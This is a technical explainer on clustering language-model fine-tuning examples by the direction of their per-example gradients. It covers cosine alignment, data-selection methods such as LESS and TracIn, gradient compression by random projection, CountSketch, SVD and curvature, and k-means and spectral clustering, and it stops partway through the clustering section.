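# Grouping training examples by the direction of their gradients

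## Why the direction of a gradient can be used to group examples

Gradient-based grouping methods sort training examples by how each would change a machine learning model. Training on an example shifts the model's internal numbers in some direction. The methods compute this direction for every example and group examples whose directions are similar. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at the stage where developers adapt a general model to particular tasks.

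Researchers use the groups to trace a model's behaviour back to its data, to select or order training data, and to train a separate specialist on each group. They disagree on whether the groups correspond to skills. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that gradients pick out data that exercises the kind of reasoning a task needs. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that gradients depend mostly on the form of the expected answer, such as a letter or a yes or no.

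### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss measures how far off the model was on an example. In fine-tuning, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

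The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise as that parameter increased. The vector points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so a training step goes the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, often a hundred or more, but grouping requires a separate gradient for each example, called the per-example gradient.

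Fine-tuning repeats such steps on a model already trained on a huge amount of general text, using a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each per-example gradient has billions of entries. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that a layer with input x computes Wx + BAx. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, this leaves about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter BA doesn't affect the layer's output until training begins.

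Most gradient grouping on language models uses LoRA, because training only a small adapter shortens the gradient vectors. Xia and colleagues used an adapter with 135 million parameters for Llama-2-7B, just under 2% of the model's seven billion. The gradients then describe how training on an example would change the adapter, with the rest of the model fixed.

### What a step on one example does to another

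Take two training examples, i and j, with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ at the same parameters. A step on example i moves the parameters by −η gᵢ. For a small move, the loss on example j changes by about the sum, over all parameters, of j's derivative times the distance that parameter moved. That sum is a dot product, so:

change in the loss on j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

If the dot product is positive, training on i also lowers the loss on j, and the two examples reinforce each other. If it is negative, training on i raises the loss on j, and they interfere. If it is zero, a step on one barely changes the loss on the other. At equal step size, training on i changes the loss on j by the same amount as training on j changes the loss on i.

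In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) used this equivalence to study how image classifiers generalise. On a dataset with 100 image classes, they found that gradients aligned most strongly between images of the same class. They also found raised alignment between different classes in the same broader category, although the network had trained only on the fine labels. Gradients can therefore reflect structure that is absent from the training labels, which is why they are worth grouping.

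A dot product mixes two things, the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them. Dividing by the lengths leaves the cosine of the angle:

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (length of gᵢ × length of gⱼ)

This cosine is the gradient alignment of the two examples. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite) and has the same sign as the dot product.

With text, the choice between dot products and cosines matters. Xia and colleagues observed that short answers have much larger gradients than long ones, because averaging over many tokens cancels part of each token's gradient. When they picked training data by raw dot product for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the chosen answers averaged 11 tokens, against 105 in a random sample. On two other benchmarks, data picked this way did slightly worse than random data. Using cosines removed most of that disadvantage, and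 later work on grouping has generally kept them, although a cosine gives only the direction of the effect and not its size.

### Four gradients worked through

Suppose a model has only two parameters and four training examples, with gradients A = (3, 1), B = (2, 1), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−2, 3). The dot product of A and B is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. Their lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine is 7/√50, or 0.99. The other pairs work the same way:

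| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Change in one loss after a step of 0.1 on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.99 | −0.7 |
| C and D | 8 | 0.99 | −0.8 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| A and C | −1 | −0.14 | +0.1 |
| B and D | −1 | −0.12 | +0.1 |
| A and D | −3 | −0.26 | +0.3 |

Two groups stand out, {A, B} and {C, D}. A step of 0.1 on A lowers the loss on B by about 0.7 and raises the loss on D by about 0.3.

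Finding the groups among thousands of examples requires a clustering algorithm. The algorithm usually represents each group by its centroid, the average gradient of its members. It assigns every example to the nearest centroid, recomputes the centroids, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the example with four gradients, the centroids are (2.5, 1) and (−1.5, 2.5), and each gradient has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its group's centroid.

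In the same example, averaging all four gradients gives (0.5, 1.75), and a step of 0.1 along that average lowers all four losses, A's by about 0.33 and D's by about 0.43. If two copies of the model instead each take one step on the centroid of a single group, A's loss falls by 0.85 and D's by 1.05. Mixing the groups therefore loses more than half of this progress. However, each separate copy gets worse at the other group's examples, so we need a way to choose which copy handles a new input.

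In a space of a million dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of around 0.001 in magnitude. Most pairs of examples therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients, and even a modest positive cosine can be meaningful.

### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly over the step. The largest term it leaves out grows with the square of the step size and depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Suppose the loss on B had a curvature of 1 in every direction. A step of size η on A would then change it by −7η + 5η². At η = 0.1 the change is −0.65, close to the formula's estimate of −0.7. At η = 1 it is −2, compared with an estimate of −7. When η is above 1.4, the step increases the loss on B, even though the two gradients have a cosine of 0.99.

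Ordinary training steps seem to be small enough for gradients to predict their effects accurately. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted and actual loss changes at each step for 100 test images, using a small classifier of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. For language models, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a squared correlation of about 1 between a gradient dot product and the exact change after one step. It attributes this to the small learning rates and the cap on gradient length that are normally used in fine-tuning.

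The straight-line prediction fails when the step is too large. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved one layer of a language model along a gradient scaled to length 1 and measured the change in the target token's output score. In models including OLMo-3-7B, the prediction held for moves up to 0.01 but failed at 0.1. The test measured each example's effect on its own output, so it checks the straight-line assumption but not transfer between examples.

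A more serious problem for grouping is that gradients depend on the network's parameters, which change during training. In the image experiments of Fort and colleagues, gradients at first aligned only within classes, then also between classes as the network learned. Once the network began to memorise its training data, alignment fell towards zero even within a class. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), by contrast, reports that similarity between examples in gradient space stayed fairly stable throughout training on handwritten digits.

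For language models, the problem appears to arise mainly at the start of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues chose training data for Llama-2-7B using gradients computed before any fine-tuning. The model trained on that data averaged 46.2 points across three benchmarks, barely above the 46.0 for randomly chosen data. When they first warmed up the model with a short fine-tuning run on a random 5% of the data, the same approach reached 49.3. The two runs also used different scoring formulas, but in a separate comparison that difference accounted for less than a point. A much longer warm-up on all the data added only 1.2 points. Groups computed after a brief warm-up will therefore probably hold better than groups computed before any fine-tuning, though they may not last to the end of a long run.

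The estimate also adds up the effects of examples without accounting for overlap. Xia and colleagues point out that two copies of one example receive the same score, even though the second would help less than the first. This error should be largest within a tight group, because its members change the model in similar ways and provide much of the same improvement. The estimate also predicts only changes in loss. A lower loss on an answer usually goes with better performance on the task, but in instruction tuning it may not.

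### Grouping by gradient and grouping by subject

The more familiar way to group texts is by topic, using existing labels or text embeddings. A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An embedding of the prompt depends only on the prompt's words, while a gradient also depends on the example's target answer and the model's current predictions.

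If two training examples have the same yes-or-no question but opposite answers, and the model gives all its probability to "yes" and "no", then raising the probability of one answer lowers that of the other. The two gradients therefore point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but an embedding of the question is identical for both examples. Conversely, a question about tax and a programming exercise can share almost no vocabulary, and training on them can still change the parameters in compatible ways.

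In *GRADIENTSPACE*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) took 500 pairs of texts from a sentence-similarity benchmark and found little correlation between the cosine similarity of each pair's embeddings and that of its LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B. This result comes from one model and from texts that were not written as fine-tuning data, so the degree of mismatch may differ in other settings. When the researchers clustered real fine-tuning data, some groups combined examples with different subject labels, such as finance and code.

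Unlike groups based on embeddings, groups based on gradients depend on the particular model and the point in training at which the gradients are computed, so a different model may divide the same data differently. If the model already answers an example with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero and its direction may be little more than noise.

### From gradient conflict to gradient groups

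Several lines of research began using the dot product between gradients at about the same time. One started in multi-task learning, where a single network trains on several tasks at once and sometimes performs worse than separate networks would. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) called two task gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. They argued that conflict does harm when it coincides with strong curvature and one gradient is much longer than the other. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and a linear estimate of the step's effect overstates the dominant task's gain and understates the other task's loss. They did not consider conflict harmful by itself, because following the average gradient still lowers the combined loss.

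Their remedy removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. For A and D above, it changes A from (3, 1) to roughly (2.54, 1.69), which is perpendicular to D, so a small step along it no longer raises D's loss. The procedure requires knowing which task each example belongs to. Fine-tuning data often lack task labels, and clustering by gradient is one way to do without them.

Data attribution, the study of which training data produced a given prediction, was the source of a second line. The method of Garima and colleagues, TracIn, starts from an accounting identity. If training uses one example per step, the total fall in the loss on a test example is the sum of the falls at each step, and each of those can go to the account of the example used in that step. Tracking this exactly would mean fixing the test example in advance and measuring its loss at every step. TracIn replaces each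 fall with the dot-product estimate, and its practical version evaluates that estimate only at checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training:

influence of i on j = η₁ (gᵢ · gⱼ at checkpoint 1) + η₂ (gᵢ · gⱼ at checkpoint 2) + …

Examples with a positive total are proponents of the prediction, and examples with a negative total are opponents. Unlike the older influence functions, TracIn doesn't require calculating curvature.

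To test the method, Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of a set of small photographs and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss, expecting the mislabelled ones to rank highest. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods. Different checkpoints revealed different errors, with deer and frogs appearing early in training and trucks later. Using a few checkpoints instead of the whole run can therefore miss some errors, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this as a weakness of the method.

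LESS turned the same estimate from explaining a finished model to choosing data for a new one. A user supplies a few examples of a target task, and the method looks in a large pool for training examples whose steps would lower the loss on them. Besides preferring cosines, Xia and colleagues had to allow for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and rescales every parameter's step accordingly, so the actual step does not follow the raw gradient. Their score compares the target's gradient g with the candidate's Adam step Γ (gamma) at each checkpoint of the warm-up run:

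score = η₁ cos(Γ₁, g₁) + η₂ cos(Γ₂, g₂) + …

When the target has several subtasks, the method averages the gradients within each subtask and keeps each candidate's highest score across the subtasks. It then selects the top 5% of the pool as the training set. Training on that 5% beat training on the whole pool in five of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The stored gradient vectors have since become a common way to represent training data. For example, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses them for both its candidate pool and its target examples.

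LESS still needs a target gradient to compare training examples against. In *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) assumed that the model's later tasks are unknown during training. They therefore compared the training examples' gradients with one another, clustered the examples by gradient direction, and trained one adapter on each cluster.

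## Computing a gradient for each example and compressing it

Computing a separate gradient for each training example requires choosing which parameters and tokens to include, when in training to compute the gradient, and whether to rescale it. The resulting vectors are usually too long to store, so they must then be compressed. All of these decisions affect which examples are grouped together.

### Which parameters

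A full gradient covers every parameter of the model. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that one full gradient takes up 4.7 GB for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, so the gradients for a thousand examples would take up almost five terabytes. *Beyond Similarity* (2025), which selects data for models of seven and eight billion parameters, uses LoRA gradients because full gradients are so large, and leaves open whether full gradients would select better data.

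If later training will update only an adapter, the adapter's gradient also covers exactly the parameters that will change. But adapters vary widely, and gradients from two different adapters on the same model could group the same data differently. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, adapted only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers of Gemma-3 4B, which left 2.2 million trainable parameters, compared with 135 million for Xia and colleagues.

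Kim and colleagues used gradients from the body of the network but left out the embedding and unembedding tables, which hold a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Two examples with the answer "B" both change the vector for "B", whatever their questions are about. Leaving out the tables prevents this overlap from making their gradients align by itself.

Gradients from a few layers can give a better signal than the full gradient. Hinterleitner and colleagues paraphrased 988 instruction-and-answer pairs and checked whether each paraphrase's gradient was closest to that of its original, among five candidates with similar wording. With the full gradient, the original was closest 99.3% of the time. When the model instead wrote its own answer to the paraphrased instruction, the figure fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Using only a small set of layers raised it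 to about 36%. The researchers chose those layers by their score on this same task, so some of the gain may not carry over to other uses.

### Which tokens

The fall from 99.3% to 21.8% suggests that a gradient depends heavily on the exact text of the answer. Xia et al. and Kim et al. compute the loss on the answer tokens only. Instruction tuning normally trains on those tokens, so the gradient is the update the example would contribute in training.

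A long answer may mix several kinds of content, such as a calculation and an explanation in words. Xia and colleagues warn that the average of the tokens' gradients becomes ambiguous for long, open-ended answers. Using a separate gradient for each token would avoid this, but they judged that it would take far too much computation.

Li and colleagues compute gradients from the instruction tokens only. They leave out the answers because they later compare the groups with new questions, which have no answers yet. A language model processes text from left to right, so its loss on the instruction cannot depend on the answer that follows. Two examples with the same yes-or-no question and opposite answers have a cosine of −1 when the gradient covers the answer, but their instruction gradients are identical and have a cosine of 1. Instruction gradients therefore cannot separate examples whose answers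 conflict. They also reflect the answer format only as far as the instruction states or implies it, so Kim and colleagues' finding about answer format does not transfer directly to groups made this way.

### Which checkpoint

Sridharan and colleagues, like Xia and colleagues, warm up the model on 5% of the data before computing gradients. It is less clear how many checkpoints to save from the warm-up. When Xia and colleagues used four checkpoints to select data, the average score was 49.3, compared with 47.8 when they used one.

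Min, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with *GIST*, a method for selecting data for a target task. On Llama-3.2-3B, selecting with gradients from the first epoch (one pass through the warm-up data) led to an average score of 57.8, against 56.8 for four epochs combined. On TyDiQA, a test of reading comprehension in several languages, the first epoch alone gave 69.2% and the fourth alone 64.3%. They attribute the decline to the target gradients concentrating in fewer directions as training continues. The two studies used different models and scoring formulas, so they don't settle the question. But in both, a single checkpoint beat random selection with roughly a quarter of the computation needed to combine checkpoints.

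Li and colleagues fine-tune on all the data for two epochs and average each example's vectors from the two checkpoints. As written, their formula multiplies each vector by the learning rate, which declines to zero over the run, so the earlier checkpoint should dominate the average. Rosser instead takes gradients from the finished model, which suits the different purpose of explaining what that model has learned.

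### Raw gradients, Adam steps and coupled parameters

A method can cluster either the raw gradients or the Adam steps. Leaving aside small corrections, the Adam step Γ for an example with gradient g is:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

Γ = m / √v

The squaring and the division apply to each parameter separately. Li and colleagues cluster these Adam-adjusted vectors, which are closer to the actual training steps than raw gradients are.

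The adjustment can hide conflicts between gradients, which is a problem for clustering. At the usual setting of β₁ = 0.9, a running average shared by all the examples gets nine tenths of the weight in m. Take the gradients A = (3, 1) and D = (−2, 3) from the earlier example, and suppose the running average is (0.5, 1.75), the mean of the four gradients there, and v is the same for both parameters. A then becomes (0.75, 1.675) and D becomes (0.25, 1.875), so their cosine rises from −0.26 to 0.96. The effect should be weaker in a large model, because most gradients are nearly perpendicular to each other and their average is much shorter than any one of them.

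Adam's rescaling also treats the parameters as independent of one another. Min and colleagues proved that LoRA parameters generally are not. In an adapter BA, changing the entry in row k and column j of A shifts the whole of column j of the weight matrix W along column k of B. Two entries in the same row of A shift two columns of W along the same direction, and the curvature that links the entries is:

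curvature between A_kj and A_kl = B_kᵀ H_jl B_k

B_k is column k of B, and H_jl is the part of the loss's curvature that links columns j and l of W. Unless this product is zero, the best change to one entry depends on the change to the other.

A case with two parameters shows how much treating parameters as independent can distort a comparison of gradients. Let each parameter have a curvature of 1 and let the curvature between them be 0.9. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and rescaling each parameter separately keeps them perpendicular. A step that takes the full curvature into account multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix. Under the inner product defined by that inverse, the two gradients have a cosine of −0.9, a strong conflict that separate rescaling cannot detect.

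The theorem shows that rescaling each parameter separately is a poor substitute for curvature, but not that Γ mispredicts training, since Adam also rescales parameters separately. The case for GIST's alternative, which compares gradients within the main directions of the target task, therefore depends on its results. Min and colleagues report larger average gains than LESS on all three models they tested: 6.2 points against 5.9, 4.5 against 3.3, and 1.5 against 1.1. On Llama-3.2-3B, the second model, GIST's lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.2 when it uses four checkpoints, as LESS does, so most of its lead on that model came from using one early checkpoint rather than from how it compares gradients.

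### Unit length

Most grouping methods then scale every gradient to length 1, so that short answers with large gradients do not dominate. Li and colleagues tested this step with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Without the scaling, average accuracy on four sets of maths problems fell from 27.00% to 26.51%.

Scaling gradients to unit length discards some information about data quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* that higher-quality instruction and reasoning data usually have gradients with a lower nuclear norm, a measure of size, and a higher effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a layer's gradient spreads. Scaling removes the difference in nuclear norm but keeps the difference in effective rank. A group of unit gradients can therefore include both good and bad examples that push the model the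 same way, so anyone who wants to filter for quality may need to do so separately.

### What the gradients cost to compute and store

Rosser's 5,000 examples, with 2.2 million numbers each at 4 bytes per number, take up 44 GB. After compression to 6,800 dimensions they take up 136 MB. The pool of Xia and colleagues was far larger:

| Examples | Numbers per gradient | Storage for one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
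| 5,000 | 2.2 million (LoRA) | 44 GB |
| 5,000 | 6,800 (compressed) | 136 MB |
| 270,000 | 135 million (LoRA) | 146 TB |
| 270,000 | 8,192 (compressed) | 8.8 GB |

Xia and colleagues report that the compressed gradients from four checkpoints take up 17.7 GB, which works out to 2 bytes per number. Computing the gradients took most of the time, at 48 hours on one A100 GPU, while selecting data from the finished store took less than a minute.

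Software libraries reduce that expense by not always building the gradient in full. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the gradient for one example is a sum over its T tokens:

gradient of W = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ

Here a₁ is the layer's input at the first token, and g₁ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can keep these two sets of vectors instead of multiplying them out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an example of 512 tokens, this requires storing 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving disappears at 2,048 tokens, or at about eight tokens for a LoRA matrix with 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, so this technique mainly helps with full gradients.

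The library can also calculate the dot product of two gradients directly from these vectors, by summing over every pair of tokens t from one example and s from the other:

gᵢ · gⱼ = sum of (a_t · a_s) × (g_t · g_s)

The number of pairs grows with the square of the text length, so building the gradients takes less computation for long texts. For each layer, the library estimates how many operations each method needs and uses the one that needs fewer. Because it keeps each token's vectors separate, the library can also attribute an effect to individual tokens.

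Liu and colleagues found that their library averaged 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library, and they ran it with models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs. With a model of three billion parameters, its curvature-based methods used about 14% as much GPU memory as Bergson's and 17.5% to 21% as much as Kronfluence's. These are the developers' own benchmarks, on texts of 512 tokens. Part of the advantage over these two libraries comes from compression, since both keep their curvature estimates at full size.

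### Random projection and CountSketch

Random projection multiplies the gradient by a matrix R of random numbers with m rows, where m is much smaller than the number of parameters:

short gradient = (1/√m) × R g

Xia et al. and Li et al. both fill R with +1 and −1 at equal odds and set m to 8,192. Each entry of the short gradient is a sum of all the original entries with random signs. A single sum gives little information about a gradient, but the sums for two similar gradients tend to be close. If we multiply each sum for one gradient by the matching sum for the other, the average of these products over thousands of sums approaches the original dot product.

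The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says how many dimensions are enough. For n vectors, a number of dimensions proportional to

log(n) / ε²

keeps the distance between every pair within a factor of 1 ± ε. The original number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Going from 5,000 examples to 270,000 requires only about 1.5 times as many dimensions, but halving the error requires four times as many.

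This guarantee is loose for cosines because most gradients are nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular gradients of length 1 are √2 apart, and a 5% error in that distance changes their cosine by about 0.1. The typical error is much smaller. For nearly perpendicular gradients compressed to m dimensions, the cosine has a standard error of about 1/√m, which is 0.011 at 8,192 dimensions and 0.044 at 512. A true cosine of 0.005 would be too small to distinguish from zero at either size.

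This noise affects clustering less than it affects comparisons of single pairs. If the members of a large group have an average cosine of 0.04 with one another, each has a cosine of about 0.2 (the square root of 0.04) with the group's centroid, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual members. An error of 0.011 is small compared with 0.2.

Hinterleitner and colleagues projected gradients to 1% of their original size and found that the resulting cosines had a similarity of about 0.999 or higher to those from the full gradients. However, 1% of their gradient is still about 12 million dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about projecting to 8,192 dimensions. They estimated that the projection would take 53 GPU hours even with all the gradients already saved, compared with about four hours for their method of choosing layers.

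The bottleneck is the size of the random matrix. Reducing the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix to 4,096 numbers takes a random matrix with 69 billion entries. Projecting the layer's inputs and its output derivatives separately, each to 64 dimensions, also gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two random matrices it needs have only about 524,000 entries in total. The dattri-LLM library offers this option, and *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, uses the same kind of projection.

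CountSketch, which Kim and colleagues use with 16,384 dimensions, avoids the matrix altogether. It assigns every parameter i at random to one of the 16,384 buckets and gives it a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1. The short gradient has one number per bucket:

bucket b = sum of sᵢ × gᵢ over the parameters i in bucket b

This compression uses each entry of the gradient only once, instead of once for every dimension of the compressed gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, each parameter's contribution keeps its correct value because its sign multiplied by itself is 1. Products of different parameters that share a bucket have random signs and cancel on average. The dot product is therefore correct in expectation, and the typical error in the cosine is about 0.008 at this compressed size.

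### SVD and the loss of rare groups

Random projection takes no account of the data. Singular value decomposition (SVD) instead finds the directions along which the gradients at hand vary most. It stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix G and factorises it:

G = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of parameters. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much of the gradients lies along each direction, from the most to the least. Keeping the first k directions reduces each gradient to k numbers. The explained-variance ratio gives the share of the total that these directions retain, where r is the number of nonzero singular values:

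(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

Sridharan and colleagues try thresholds from 80% to 95%. They run SVD on a small sample to estimate the number of groups and the starting centroids, and then assign examples to groups using the full LoRA gradients.

Min and colleagues apply SVD to the gradients of the target task. For the 285 target examples from the MMLU benchmark, 150 directions retain 95% of the variance. Finding them takes about a minute, because the calculation needs only the 285 by 285 table of dot products between gradients. In one test, accuracy was 62.1% with 10 directions, 62.9% with 150 and 62.5% with all 285. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, so accuracy was not very sensitive to the number of directions.

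Min and colleagues stored their gradients in 217 MB, compared with 75 GB for LESS in the same setting, a reduction of about 350-fold. The reduction is about 80-fold when measured against the 17.7 GB that Xia and colleagues report for a store of the same dimensions. Unlike a randomly projected store, which works for any target, their store works for only one. A new target has new directions, so it requires another pass over all the training data.

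For clustering, the greater danger is that SVD can delete a rare group. Suppose 990 gradients of length 1 point along one axis and 10 point along another, perpendicular axis. The squared singular values are 990 and 10, so the first direction explains 99% of the variation. A 95% threshold keeps only that direction, and the ten rare gradients become zero vectors. If the rare gradients had a slight positive cosine with the common ones, SVD would keep only the part they share, and scaling to unit length would make them identical to the majority. Random projection to 8,192 dimensions would keep the two groups nearly perpendicular.

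Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of SVD, subtracts the average gradient first. In this example, that would preserve the rare group's direction, because the only variation left is the difference between the two groups. But with two common groups of 495 and the same rare group of 10, the first component separates the common groups and explains 97% of the variation, so a 95% threshold again discards the direction that distinguishes the rare group. Real gradients are noisier and spread over many directions, so a 95% threshold keeps more directions and is more likely to preserve a tight rare group. The risk is greatest for small, loosely aligned groups, which may include the unusual behaviours that someone auditing a dataset would most want to find.

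### Projection onto curvature directions

A third approach chooses directions by the curvature of the loss. In directions of high curvature, small changes in the weights have large effects, and gradients tend to be large too, so these directions can dominate every comparison. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its curvature gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular because the first direction no longer outweighs the second.

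The full curvature matrix of a language model is far too large to compute. EKFAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it layer by layer from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing the derivatives at its outputs. From these it obtains a set of directions q₁, q₂ and so on, called eigenvectors, and estimates the curvature λ along each one. Rosser keeps the top 50 directions for each of 136 adapter modules, which gives the 6,800 dimensions in the table above, and rescales each coordinate:

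coordinate j = (qⱼ · g) / √(λⱼ + c)

The small constant c prevents division by numbers close to zero. Without the truncation and the constant, the dot product of two gradients rescaled this way would equal the score that influence functions use, gᵢᵀ F⁻¹ gⱼ, where F is the approximate curvature matrix. *Between Gradient and Natural Gradient* (2026), which compares ways of initialising LoRA adapters, treats raw gradients, Adam-like scaling and this kind of rescaling as settings of a single formula that varies how strongly the curvature counts.

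Using curvature directions poses much the same risk to rare groups as using SVD. A common estimate of F is the average of ggᵀ over the training examples, so its leading directions are ones that many examples share. The division strengthens the weaker remaining directions but cannot restore the ones already dropped. Rosser acknowledges that the projection discards information, and measures the coherence of the resulting groups on the original gradients, which have 2.2 million entries.

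Some methods save more work by projecting the gradients at random first and estimating the curvature in the smaller space. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma does not cover this, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*. The lemma protects distances, but the score depends on the inverse of a matrix that the projection has changed. They proved that without the constant c, the projection needs at least as many dimensions as F has directions with nonzero curvature. In large models that number is typically close to the number of training examples. With the constant, the requirement depends on the effective dimension:

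effective dimension = sum over j of λⱼ / (λⱼ + c)

For example, suppose F has 10 directions with a curvature of 1 and 990 with a curvature of 0.001. Without the constant, the projection needs at least 1,000 dimensions. With c = 0.1, the effective dimension is about 19, and the required projection size grows in proportion to it, with a multiplier that depends on the desired accuracy. The projection size and the constant therefore have to be chosen together. Methods that only compare plain cosines do not have this problem.

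### How compression affects accuracy

Li and colleagues' method, ELREA, trains one adapter per cluster and combines the adapters' predictions. Its accuracy fell when they shrank the random projection from 8,192 dimensions to 512. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 512-dimension version did worse than a single adapter trained on all the data. In Xia and colleagues' data selection experiments, larger projections also did better, and every size from 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions beat random selection.

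Using PCA with 256 dimensions lowered ELREA's average on the four sets of maths problems from 27.33% to 26.27%, slightly below the 26.39% of a single adapter. K-means with the same 256 dimensions reached 27.00%, so the loss also depended on the clustering algorithm. On one of the four sets, SVAMP, the score rose under PCA from 57.86% to 60.00%. A difference of about one point in this experiment is weak evidence about any particular method of compression.

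Sridharan and colleagues go further, claiming that random projection loses accuracy and that clustering should use the full LoRA gradients. Their evidence is that their method, GradientSpace, outscored ELREA by an average of 4.2 points. But GradientSpace also uses a different clustering algorithm and sends each question to a single expert, whereas ELREA combines the predictions of all its experts. Any of these differences could account for the gain. To isolate the effect of projection, one would need to run GradientSpace on both full and projected gradients, with everything else the same. Projection to 8,192 dimensions introduces an error of about 0.011 in each cosine, so it should mainly affect examples whose cosines with their two nearest centroids differ by no more than 0.01 or 0.02.

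## Clustering the gradients and choosing the number of groups

A clustering algorithm divides the examples into groups based on their compressed gradients. Most algorithms need the number of groups, K, in advance. Fine-tuning data rarely comes with a correct K, so researchers either try several values and score the results or start from a guess and adjust it.

### K-means on unit-length gradients

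K-means, the algorithm from the example with four gradients, starts from K chosen centroids. Spherical k-means is the version that suits gradients. It assigns each unit-length gradient to the centroid with which it has the highest cosine similarity, and scales each new centroid back to length 1. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses spherical k-means to sort training examples into 512 groups, but it clusters the activity of a model's internal features, not gradients.

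The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the centroid nearest to a gradient is also the one best aligned with it.

Scaling causes trouble when a gradient is close to zero, because its direction may be mostly noise. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the absolute values of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the output scores add up to 2(1 − p). This sum is 1 when p is 0.5 but only 0.002 when p is 0.999. *Anatomy of Post-Training* sets aside the weakest 5% of its examples (12,993 examples) before clustering, and gradient methods could do the same.

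K-means suits large datasets because each round compares every example with only K centroids. According to *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026), the method's main weaknesses are that it assumes roughly round groups and often settles on a poor solution. Suppose six gradients form three pairs, at 0° and 10°, 90° and 100°, and 180° and 190°. If two of the three starting centroids are at 0° and 10° and the other is at 135°, k-means splits the first pair and merges the other two, and further rounds don't correct this. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the best result.

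### Spectral clustering on a similarity matrix

Spectral clustering works from a table of similarities between all pairs of examples. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied it to the gradients of 10,000 individual tokens, using a language model with 19 million parameters outside its embedding tables. They measured similarity by the angle between two gradients:

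similarity = 1 − angle / 180°

The value is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones.

The algorithm treats the table S as a network, with examples as nodes and similarities as the strengths of the links. It sums each row to get the total strength of each node's links, puts the totals on the diagonal of a matrix D, and forms L = D − S, usually rescaled. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues change little between strongly linked examples. Each example's entries in K of these eigenvectors become its coordinates, and k-means groups the examples in this smaller space.

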